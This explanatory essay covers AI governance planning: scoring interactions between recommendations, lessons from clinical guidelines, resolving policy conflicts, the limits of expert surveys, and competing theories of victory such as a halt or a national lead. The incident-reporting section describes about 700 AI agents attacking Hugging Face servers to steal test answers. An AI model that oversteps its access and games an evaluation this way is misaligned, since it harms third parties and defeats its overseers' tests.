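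Each pair of recommendations needs two scores, because influence often differs by direction. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of electricity in rural homes, which helps children's education by letting them do homework in the evening. Better education does much less to bring electricity to the home.

The International Council for Science applied this method on a large scale in *A Guide to SDG Interactions* (2017). Teams of scientists started from four of the Sustainable Development Goals, on hunger, health, energy and the oceans, and scored the most important links between their targets and those of the other goals. Of the 316 interactions they scored, 238 were positive, 66 negative and 12 neutral. They found no case in which reaching one target would make another impossible. This is encouraging for anyone combining ambitious goals, but the teams chose which links to score. The 169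 targets form 14,196 pairs, so the teams scored just over 2% of them, and the rest may contain a different mix.

Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Systemic and Contextual Priority Setting for Implementing the 2030 Agenda*, scored every pairing in a smaller set of 34 targets, two from each of the 17 goals. They asked how progress on each target would affect progress on each of the others in Sweden, which took 34 × 33 = 1,122 scores. Adding up the scores for a target's effects on the others gives its total direct influence, which was highest for effective public institutions. They then added indirect effects, which arise when one target helps another, which helps a third.

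The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If sᵢⱼ is the effect of action i on action j, and Dᵢ is the total of row i, the overall influence of action i is

Tᵢ = Dᵢ + ½ Σⱼ sᵢⱼDⱼ

The ½ gives indirect effects half the weight of direct ones. The next table applies the formula to four proposals from the example documents, using illustrative scores.

| Effect of… | on computing reports | on verification | on a slowdown | on the US lead | Direct total | With indirect effects |
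|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports on computing power | – | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Verification technology | +1 | – | +2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Agreement to slow AI development | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Larger US lead over China | 0 | 0 | −1 | – | −1 | −1.5 |

Reports on computing power, for instance, have a direct total of 2. They help verification, which has a total of 3, and the agreement, which has a total of 1. Adding half of those two totals, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, raises the reports' total to 4.

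The result depends heavily on a few uncertain scores. The effect of a larger American lead on reaching an agreement is scored −1 in the table, on the assumption that the lead would make an agreement slightly harder to reach. If it would make one slightly easier, that score becomes +1 and the influence of the lead changes from −1.5 to +1.5. A planner should therefore write a reason next to each score, and recalculate with the signs of the disputed scores reversed.

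High totals also don't show which measures are most valuable. Air filtration would score close to zero against everything else in the plan, yet it might save millions of people from an engineered virus. The scale also doesn't distinguish an action that is necessary for another from one that merely helps a good deal, since both can score +2. Todd, for example, says that a pause won't be practical without verification. The matrix needs a separate mark for necessary actions, or the planner may schedule verification after the pause agreement.

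### Lessons from patients with several diseases

Doctors have long had this problem, because committees write clinical guidelines for one disease at a time, but many older patients have several. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005) describes a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. If her doctors followed the guideline for each condition, she would have to take 12 medicines and follow complicated instructions about diet, exercise and check-ups.

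A frontier developer could soon be in a similar position. After a serious incident, it might have to report to California within 48 hours and to the federal government within 72, while the EU code gives its signatories 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A company can meet all these deadlines, but the engineers who know what happened might have to fill in three forms while still trying to contain the model. A common form would remove most of this burden without changing any of the rules.

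In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (2015), Dumbreck and colleagues looked more systematically for dangerous combinations. They checked the drugs recommended in British guidelines for diabetes, depression and heart failure against guidelines for other common conditions. For diabetes alone, they found 32 potentially serious interactions between a recommended drug and another disease, and 133 between recommended drugs. The guidelines mentioned few of them. However, 27 of the 32 drug-disease interactions involved chronic kidney disease, so a doctor can avoid most of these by checking a diabetic patient's kidneys before prescribing. Conflicts between AI recommendations may also cluster around a few measures, such as access to model weights, and it makes sense to check these first.

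*Mitigation of Adverse Interactions in Pairs of Clinical Practice Guidelines Using Constraint Logic Programming* (Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, 2013) automates part of this work. It turns two guidelines into logical conditions and has a program look for a treatment that satisfies both. For example, a patient who has had a minor stroke should normally take aspirin, but a patient with an ulcer should avoid it, so the guidelines conflict for a patient with both conditions. If the program finds no acceptable treatment, it tries changes that experts have written in advance, such as replacing aspirin with another drug. A planner could similarly keep a list of standard fixes for conflicting recommendations.

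These studies depended on a reference work of known interactions, and planners working on AI don't have one. Doctors can look up whether two drugs are dangerous together because others have tested the combination or seen it harm patients, but very few pairs of AI safety measures have been tested. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) assessed a method for predicting whether technical defences interfere with each other. The method's accuracy was 90% on 8 combinations that earlier researchers had tried and 81% on 30 newly tested ones.

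These conflicts can be hard to guess. Some privacy methods limit how much any single training example can affect a model, but some watermarks, which let a developer prove that a stolen model is its own, depend on a few odd examples having a strong effect. Using both may leave a developer with a watermark that doesn't work. Even so, 38 combinations is about one for every 9,000 pairs in the MIT database. All 38 concern technical defences, so they don't show how incident reporting affects whistleblowing, for example. Most scores in an interaction matrix for AI safety will be informed guesses for some time.

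### Resolving conflicts in the example documents

The planner should first reread the sources, because some conflicts exist only in summaries. There are five main ways to resolve a conflict that remains. The planner can align the values in the two rules, divide the scope so that each recommendation applies to different cases, or make one recommendation conditional on the other. These three are worth trying first because they keep both recommendations. If none works, the planner has to drop one recommendation, or record the dissent and continue with whatever both sides accept.

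To reconcile the two proposed deadlines for incident reports, it's enough to **align the values**. The California panel wants 48 hours and the Strategic Foresight Group about 72, so a plan can adopt 48. But the current law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has two deadlines. Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Replacing both with 48 hours would give developers twice as long to report the most urgent incidents. Wiblin writes that the panel's two-day limit would apply to "most reports", which leaves room for the 24-hour rule.

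A bigger difference is which incidents count. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. A shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in this case. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

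The panel would also make companies report loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The Strategic Foresight Group's list includes the theft of model weights, which can also happen without injuries. The aligned rule therefore needs a common list of incidents as well as a common deadline. A developer may not know much after 48 hours, but the current law lets it amend its report later. The EU code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A similar schedule would give emergency officials a quick warning and still give researchers the details.

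The best way to reconcile outside testing with the security of model weights is to **divide the scope**. Todd recommends both independent testing and better protection against theft, and ICT4Peace lists both among the safeguards on which governments are converging. Neither discusses whether one measure could undermine the other. Wiblin says California's plan would give evaluators full access to the people and information they need. If this meant giving every testing organisation a copy of the weights, a thief could target the organisation with the worst security.

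But testers need to run and examine a model, which they can usually do on the developer's own computers. The plan could let them question the model, including versions without safeguards, and read internal records, while the weights stay where they are. This fits a proposal, supported by the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI, to embed outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Some risk would remain, because a dishonest evaluator could still help a thief. The evaluators' unredacted findings would also go to the state, and a list of a model's weaknesses is valuable to attackers. The plan therefore needs another record that sets security standards for evaluators and regulators. California could enforce it through the proposed licences. The panel already wants the state to be able to revoke these if an auditor isn't independent or competent enough, and poor security could be another reason.

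California's shutdown power seems to conflict with the Institute for Progress report's criterion of avoiding a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. The conflict looks serious in the Governor of California's press release, which mentions only an authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed, and developers could challenge the order in court. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to act.

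The criterion allows new regulators as long as misuse is unlikely, so the planner can **make the power conditional** on these limits. The legislature would then pass the power and the limits together or not at all. Officials could still misuse the power, because an order takes effect before a judge reviews it. An official who shut down one company's model for a week could help its competitors, and Fist and colleagues' example of misuse is the concentration of power in a few companies. The planner could add a condition that a judge must hear the case within, say, 72 hours. The Institute for Progress published its report three months before the panel's, so it would be wrong to list it as an opponent of the Californian power.

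A less obvious conflict between the same two documents is harder to avoid. California's panel would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Fist and colleagues also want companies to share information about how far they have automated research, and think the need for it outweighs commercial concerns. But they "do not recommend legal mandates requiring disclosure of this information", and would keep mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. A legislature can't both require disclosure and leave it voluntary, so the planner has to choose one.

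Whether disclosure should be compulsory or voluntary depends on the rest of the plan. If the plan includes the cap on automated research, disclosure has to be compulsory, since the cap depends on it. Without the cap, voluntary disclosure might be enough to let researchers follow the general trend, though the company that has automated the most may also have the most to hide. In either case, planners should keep the rejected option in the database, with the reason for rejecting it, so that a later planner can reverse the decision if the cap fails to pass.

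The hardest case is the American lead over China. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want to extend it, whereas Todd wants to prepare for an international slowdown that would have to include China. These goals conflict less than they seem to, because Fist and colleagues want a larger lead to gain time for managing risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They also recommend work on diplomacy and verification technology, so that states that distrust each other can make agreements.

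People can reasonably disagree about the direction of the remaining possible side effect. Todd thinks China has a greater incentive to agree to a slowdown because it is behind, and a larger US lead might strengthen this incentive. But he also warns that countries might start a pre-emptive war if they expect AI to leave them behind permanently. The United States might also lose interest in an agreement if its lead grew large enough.

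Recommendations to cooperate and to compete with China conflict less when they cover different issues. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites the US Treasury Secretary's May 2026 statement that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. They can do this while competing over chips and customers. But a slowdown would limit the speed of development, which is a large part of what they compete over.

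The plan can go ahead with verification technology and preparations for diplomacy, which Todd and the Institute for Progress both support. For each measure that extends the US lead, the planner should record who expects it to help an agreement, who expects it to do harm, and what evidence each side would accept. For example, if Chinese negotiators offered inspections in return for fewer chip controls, that would support the view that the lead gives the United States leverage. If they left the talks because of new controls, the planner would have a reason to reconsider those controls.

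## What does agreement among experts show?

Nobody has the data to settle many of the judgements in a plan, such as whether a larger American lead over China would help or hinder a treaty, so planners often rely on experts. But "experts agree" can mean they agree that a risk is grave, that a measure would help, or that the measure should come first. Experts could all agree that engineered viruses are a grave danger and that air filtration would help against them, and still want the next $10 million to go elsewhere, for instance because another measure is more urgent. A planner choosing between measures needs to know which should come first, and most of the published studies didn't collect experts' views on that.

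### How a survey and a Delphi study work

In a one-round survey, researchers write a list of statements, choose a group of experts and ask them to rate each statement, usually on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then report the average ratings. This is quick, but experts don't find out if they have misunderstood a statement, and they can't share decisive arguments with each other.

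A Delphi study adds further rounds.

1. Each expert rates the items alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and show everyone the spread of the ratings and the reasons.
3. Each expert rates the items again, and may change or keep the earlier answers.
4. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

Anonymity is meant to weaken the influence of status and the pressure to conform. A young researcher may not want to contradict Geoffrey Hinton in a meeting, and a professor may not want to back down in front of colleagues. Feedback should remove disagreements that exist only because some people misread a definition or hadn't heard an argument, so the disagreements that remain are more likely to be real.

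Answers can also converge for worse reasons. Some experts may move towards the middle because they assume the majority knows better. And if dissenters drop out between rounds more often than others, agreement rises even if nobody changes their mind. So it's worth checking how many experts finished, and whether the written reasons explain why answers changed.

A Policy Delphi is a variant for questions that have no single correct answer. Its organisers look for the full range of options and the assumptions behind them, so clear disagreement counts as a useful result.

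### Agreement that a risk is grave

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025. The study covered the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

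The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Under "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. The average estimate was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for the centralisation of power.

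The 10% line is only a reference point, and some risks are close to it. False information, for example, scored 12.8% under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The figures for environmental harm come from the smallest group, 34 experts. Combining the 18 risks into one probability would also be a mistake, because the researchers never asked for a combined estimate and the risks overlap. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. A calculation that treated the risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

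The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The researchers consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that would allow an estimate of 20% where a platform gives 2%.

The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is hard to interpret as an estimate of what mitigations can achieve, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. One expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests. The researchers also didn't ask which measures work or how easy each risk is to reduce. A planner can use the study to decide which goals deserve attention, but not to choose between, say, audits and reporting rules.

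The study is more useful for deciding who should act. Experts rated how responsible seven groups are for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, received median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. However, the responsibility ratings combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. A company may contribute to unemployment without being able to do much about it, so the actor field in a record needs a more specific judgement.

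For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. More data won't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do.

### Agreement that a measure would help

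The most complete agreement comes from an older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 51 experts who replied rated 50 statements, and on average they agreed with every one. About 98% supported independent audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 individual ratings were disagreements.

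The survey helped show which practices had broad support, but it's hard to plan from. Respondents never had to weigh one practice against another or say when a company should adopt it. They took a median of 11 minutes to finish, or about 15 seconds per statement. When the researchers asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 more practices, so a company that took all this advice would have 100 practices to adopt and no guidance on which to adopt first.

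Later researchers asked narrower questions. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues sent a survey to 303 experts and received 76 replies. They asked whether each of 27 mitigations would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Respondents could give reasons and mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. The researchers also asked them to choose the ten measures that would work best together.

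Experts most widely supported reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% considered effective, depending on the risk. Support for filtering a model's inputs and outputs varied more, from 51% to 84%, and a single question about "AI risk" would not have shown this variation. The ranking also changed when experts had to choose ten measures. Banning high-stakes uses of a model ranked higher in these combinations than when rated on its own, while access for outside researchers ranked lower.

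Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out properly and that a capable regulator would supervise them. This keeps the question simple but takes for granted much of what a plan has to provide. For example, a reporting rule fails if developers don't report or if officials can't judge the reports, and the survey's assumptions exclude both problems.

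In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round Policy Delphi on the future of AI governance in Europe, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They asked European experts what would keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changes. Of 18 respondents, 15 rated sufficient resources for enforcement authorities as somewhat or very important, more than for any other factor. A planner who uses the 2024 survey to justify a reporting rule should therefore also include money and staff for the regulator, because the survey's favourable answers depend on them.

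### Agreement on what should come first

The survey that comes closest to setting priorities covers technical research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note that earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, didn't rank research directions. They listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to take part, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew. They judged an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. They judged tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

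Rating importance and tractability separately can change which work gets funded. Controlling who can access a model, and through which interfaces, scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A funder with $10 million might therefore decide not to fund it, while a government might start a larger programme. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million for such security work.

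The results for individual areas are fragile. O'Brien and colleagues rank areas by multiplying their average ratings for importance and tractability. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, averaged a perfect 5 for importance from only three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. If one of the three had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen to sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The broader pattern, that six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities, is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on a single respondent.

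In late 2022, Rethink Priorities asked survey respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, the middle level of a goal tree. This question is more useful to a funder than whether a goal is good, but it didn't require respondents to prioritise, since they could favour funding all 53. Rethink Priorities shares its summary of the results only on request, so most planners can't check which goals had the most support.

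Experts may also want something and not expect it to happen. Ojanen and colleagues found that 86% of respondents considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Severe restrictions on larger models within a few years appealed to 48%, while 9% expected them. In their comments, many respondents also praised citizen participation, but it came last when they had to rank priorities. An unlikely treaty might still be worth a few diplomats' time, so a planner shouldn't drop a measure just because experts don't expect it to happen. But the measure's record should state the judged probability, and the plan shouldn't depend on the treaty alone.

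The table shows how far each study answers the three questions.

| Study | Replies | Is the risk grave? | Would the measure help? | Should it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 107 of 229 | Yes, for AI as a whole | Not directly | Partly: support for funding each goal |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 of 92 | No | Partly: whether companies should do it | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 of 303 | No | Yes, if well enforced | Partly: the best ten of 27 |
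| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 | No | Yes, for research areas | Partly: progress for $10 million |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 of 203 | Partly | Partly: for keeping EU rules effective | Partly: importance, desirability and probability |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272, including 163 of 826 invited by email or colleagues | Yes, for 24 risks | No | No |

A plan's order depends heavily on which measures must be in place before others can work. None of the studies examined this, so a planner can't take the order from their results.

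### From agreement to truth

Agreement among experts is good evidence for a claim if they would probably have answered differently had the claim been false. There are several reasons to doubt that they would have.

**The choice of whom to invite can determine the result.** Saeri and colleagues looked for people with experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless is unlikely to have spent two years on such work. Schuett and colleagues say their sample probably leaned towards experts they knew. In the European study, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, but only one person from industry took part in that round. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each research area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best, so it's unsurprising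 that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

**The people who reply may differ from those who don't.** In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents supported independent audits. Even if all 41 experts who didn't reply were opposed, 50 of the 92, or 54%, would support audits. In the 2024 survey, support for such audits varied by risk and was lowest at 62%, or about 47 of the 76 respondents. Another 227 experts didn't reply, so the true share for that risk among all 303 could be anywhere from 16% to 90%. These extremes are unlikely, but missing replies could change the 2023 result much less. Open letters are worse than both surveys because nobody knows how many people declined to sign. The 400 signatures on the scientists' letter of October 2026 show that at least 400 scientists support it, but not what share of scientists do.

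**Experts who read the same things can make the same mistakes.** If each expert's errors were independent, the average of 272 experts would be very reliable. If the errors are correlated, the number of independent experts who would give an equally reliable average is

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, then n experts provide about as much evidence as n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 272 experts and a correlation of 0.1, n* is about 10. Inviting another thousand experts of the same kind would barely help, because n* cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. The true correlation is unknown, but a planner would learn more from a few experts with different training than from many more with the same training.

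Agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and the two papers share an author. Schuett and colleagues took some of their 50 statements from what AI companies already did or planned to do. About half of their respondents worked at such companies, and these employees agreed with the statements more than academics did. Their support for rules that would bind their own employer is encouraging, but less so when the employer already follows those rules.

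**Almost everyone can endorse a vague statement.** Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements contributed to the high agreement. On their scale from −2 to 2, safety restrictions on model use in general scored 1.8, but specific restrictions on access scored lower. Releasing a model in stages scored 1.3, and offering powerful models only through an interface the company controls scored 1.2. The 98% support for independent audits has the same weakness. Todd's standards body would publish its findings, while California's auditors would give theirs to regulators, and a supporter of audits might strongly prefer one arrangement or reject both.

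**An average can hide disagreement.** Ten experts who all rate a measure 3 out of 5 have the same average as a group split between five who rate it 1 and five who rate it 5. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, about 120 people reported expertise on dangerous capabilities, where the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5%. If 30 of them had said 70% and the other 90 had said 5%, the average would have been about the same. This split is invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

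Even a graph of the ratings may not reveal the camps. Ojanen and colleagues found that respondents gave similar scores for the size of AI's risks but had different dangers in mind. Some worried about near- and medium-term harm to society, such as the concentration of power, and others about long-term threats to human survival. The researchers noticed this only because they had asked for comments. A planner who saw only the scores might have concluded that everyone wanted the same plan.

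The word "consensus" can also mislead. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares of two neighbouring answers and called a total above 80% a high level of consensus. By this rule, there was high consensus on the prospects for severe restrictions on larger models, even though only 41% of respondents thought them unlikely and another 41% were neutral.

A second round doesn't always solve these problems. Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round, asked different questions and didn't show the first results in full. Only 12 of the 29 experts took part in both rounds. This brought in more views, which suits a Policy Delphi, but made it impossible to tell whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the other side. Saeri and colleagues did show experts the earlier ratings and reasons, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. However, the researchers pre-filled each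 expert's previous answers to save time, so an unchanged answer may reflect conviction or just reluctance to go through the form again.

A planner who cites expert support for a recommendation should record the exact question, how many people were invited and how many replied, the spread of answers, and any assumptions respondents had to make. "Experts support incident reporting" then becomes "of 303 experts invited, 76 replied, and 70% to 91% of those thought incident reporting would reduce each of four risks if it was well enforced". This is good evidence for including a reporting rule in the plan, but not for choosing between a 48-hour and a 72-hour deadline.

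### Should planners survey experts about goals at all?

Some people who work on AI strategy object to using surveys to find intermediate goals. They think planners should start from a final goal, such as human survival, and work backwards to what it requires. They would then have planners identify the main barriers, search widely for ways round them and ask others to criticise the result. This can turn up a goal or a danger that nobody had considered, whereas a survey mostly collects opinions on a list that somebody has already written.

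The 2023 survey gives this objection some support. Of the 50 extra practices that respondents suggested, only two came from more than one person. If one of the others was the best idea in the survey, counting supporters would have put it near the bottom. The critics accept that surveys are also useful for creating common knowledge. A funder may be more willing to back a goal after learning that many others would too, but their support doesn't show that the goal is good.

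Careful people who reason backwards from the same desired outcome often arrive at different goals. Someone who expects automated AI research to slow down by itself will see little need for a treaty, whereas someone who expects it to accelerate may consider a treaty essential. A person reasoning alone can't tell which steps others would reject, but a survey can show this if it asks about the steps as well as the conclusions. Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, when they expected transformative AI, and what their theory of victory was, meaning their main plan for getting through the development of such AI with lasting good results. With these answers, an analyst can check whether people who disagree about a goal also have different forecasts or plans.

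Planners can combine the two approaches by building the goal tree first and then surveying experts about its links. For example, they could ask how likely regulators would be to notice within three months that a company had fully automated its research, if companies reported their computing power every quarter. They could also ask how long an agreement to slow AI development would last without inspections. Experts can give reasons for their answers, and later events may show who was right. Where answers split into two camps, the plan needs more research or a measure that works on either view.

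Such a survey could still miss a branch that the planners left out of the tree. They should therefore invite experts to add goals and obstacles in the first round, then ask everyone to rate the additions in the second, including those that only one person proposed. Respondents to the 2023 survey added 50 practices, but nobody could rate them because the survey had only one round.

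## Can one plan serve experts who disagree about what success is?

Experts can support the same measure while wanting different things from it. Suppose two experts recommend better security at AI companies. One wants the United States to keep its lead over China. The other wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, and worries that thieves could continue that development with a stolen model. They could work together for a year or two, but if the first expert's plan succeeds, the second expert's plan has probably failed.

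Experts who disagree about what success is have different theories of victory. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, divides a theory of victory into an endgame, which is the state the world should reach, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame should reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI to almost nothing for hundreds or thousands of years. This standard is strict because small annual risks add up: at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and even at 0.1% a year it is almost 10%. The endgame should also leave people free to change their minds later, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. The strategy has to be plausible and consist of actions someone can take, so hoping that AI progress hits a technical barrier doesn't count.

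Without a theory of victory, a planner might deal with each danger separately and not notice that a measure against one makes another worse. Organisations can also pursue incompatible theories for years without realising it, because they have never written them down.

### Four theories of victory

**An enforced halt.** In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They expect states will eventually need to use it for a halt that could last decades. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, also aims to stop the development of superintelligence that nobody controls. International institutions would then keep the restrictions from collapsing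 under rivalry between states, and researchers would work out how to build transformative AI that people can control.

Supporters of a halt don't all agree on what should follow it. Convergence Analysis discusses a moratorium that could last indefinitely, whereas the other two plans use one to gain time. Barnett and Scher say that a halt is "not a complete strategy" and largely leave the next step to be decided later. Supporters could therefore disagree as soon as someone proposes to lift the halt. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a related deal that would let development continue while American and Chinese auditors inspect each other's data centres. Each country could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's AI chips were at sites it could audit, and the two would coordinate their research.

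**A lead held by one country.** Under this strategy, the US government would take charge of AI development, keep the technology from its rivals and build superintelligence first. It could then use its advantage to make other countries accept its rules. Barnett and Scher, who oppose this strategy, list seven ways it could fail, including losing the lead, a war, AI that nobody can control and a seizure of power at home.

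There was a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. Convergence Analysis recalls that the physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began. In 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. Russell also wanted an international authority with sole power to make atomic bombs, so his endgame was close to that of people who hoped for a treaty. But a government could hardly have threatened the Soviet Union with war while asking for its trust.

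Under **mutual sabotage**, the great powers would watch each other's AI projects and threaten to disable any that became too dangerous. This requires much less trust than a treaty, but it only works if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it in time.

Under **gradual regulation and resilience**, governments would let AI development continue, regulate it step by step and prepare society for the consequences. They could fund defensive uses of AI, such as in cybersecurity and pandemic protection, and restrict technologies that mainly help attackers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an American strategy of this kind, which aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to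 defend against.

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios that roughly match these theories. Their "light-touch" scenario is closest to gradual regulation, though it includes less government action than many supporters of resilience would want. Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
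|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. The ratings cover the risk if a scenario comes about, but not the chance of bringing it about. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but this doesn't affect its four risk ratings. A halt that half the world ignored would be much more dangerous than the first row suggests.

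### When a good measure becomes a harmful one

One recommendation is to protect AI data centres against sabotage by foreign states, perhaps by putting them in bunkers. This is essential for anyone who wants a national lead, since a rival could otherwise destroy the project just before it succeeds. But if states rely on the threat of mutual sabotage to restrain each other, a bunker is dangerous because it frees its owner from that threat. A rival might even attack while the bunker was still being built.

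This example is awkward because security is one of the most widely accepted recommendations. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) compared policy objectives under nine views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI, and found better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable under almost all of them. But Barnett and Scher point out that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for states to see and interfere with each other's progress.

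A planner can deal with this by splitting the recommendation and recording its effect under each theory. The entries below are one possible assessment.

| Action | Halt | National lead | Mutual sabotage | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect models from criminals and terrorists | Helps | Essential | Essential | Helps |
| Protect data centres from foreign states | Unclear | Essential | Harmful | Helps |
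| Develop ways to verify an agreement | Essential | Helps to measure the lead | Helps states to see each other's projects | Keeps an option open |
| Extend the US lead | Disputed | Essential | Harmful | Little effect |

Verification and protection from criminals are acceptable under all four theories. The other two actions have to wait until the planner knows which theory the plan follows or has found a way to limit the harm.

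### Keeping only low-regret actions

The simplest way to serve people with different theories of success is to keep the actions that none of them has much reason to regret. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) do something similar in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They set out six possible national strategies, then identify "no-regret steps" as a foundation.

Fist and colleagues use five criteria to choose low-regret measures. One is that a measure should require little sacrifice, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never materialises. Research on verification technology easily meets this criterion, but an immediate halt does not, because the world would give up a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

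But a measure can meet all five criteria and still conflict with some theories of success. Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the US lead over China, whereas Barnett and Scher call racing for a unilateral advantage highly dangerous. The criteria mainly protect against regret if automated AI research turns out to be harmless, and protect less if it turns out to be dangerous and the chosen measure made the danger worse.

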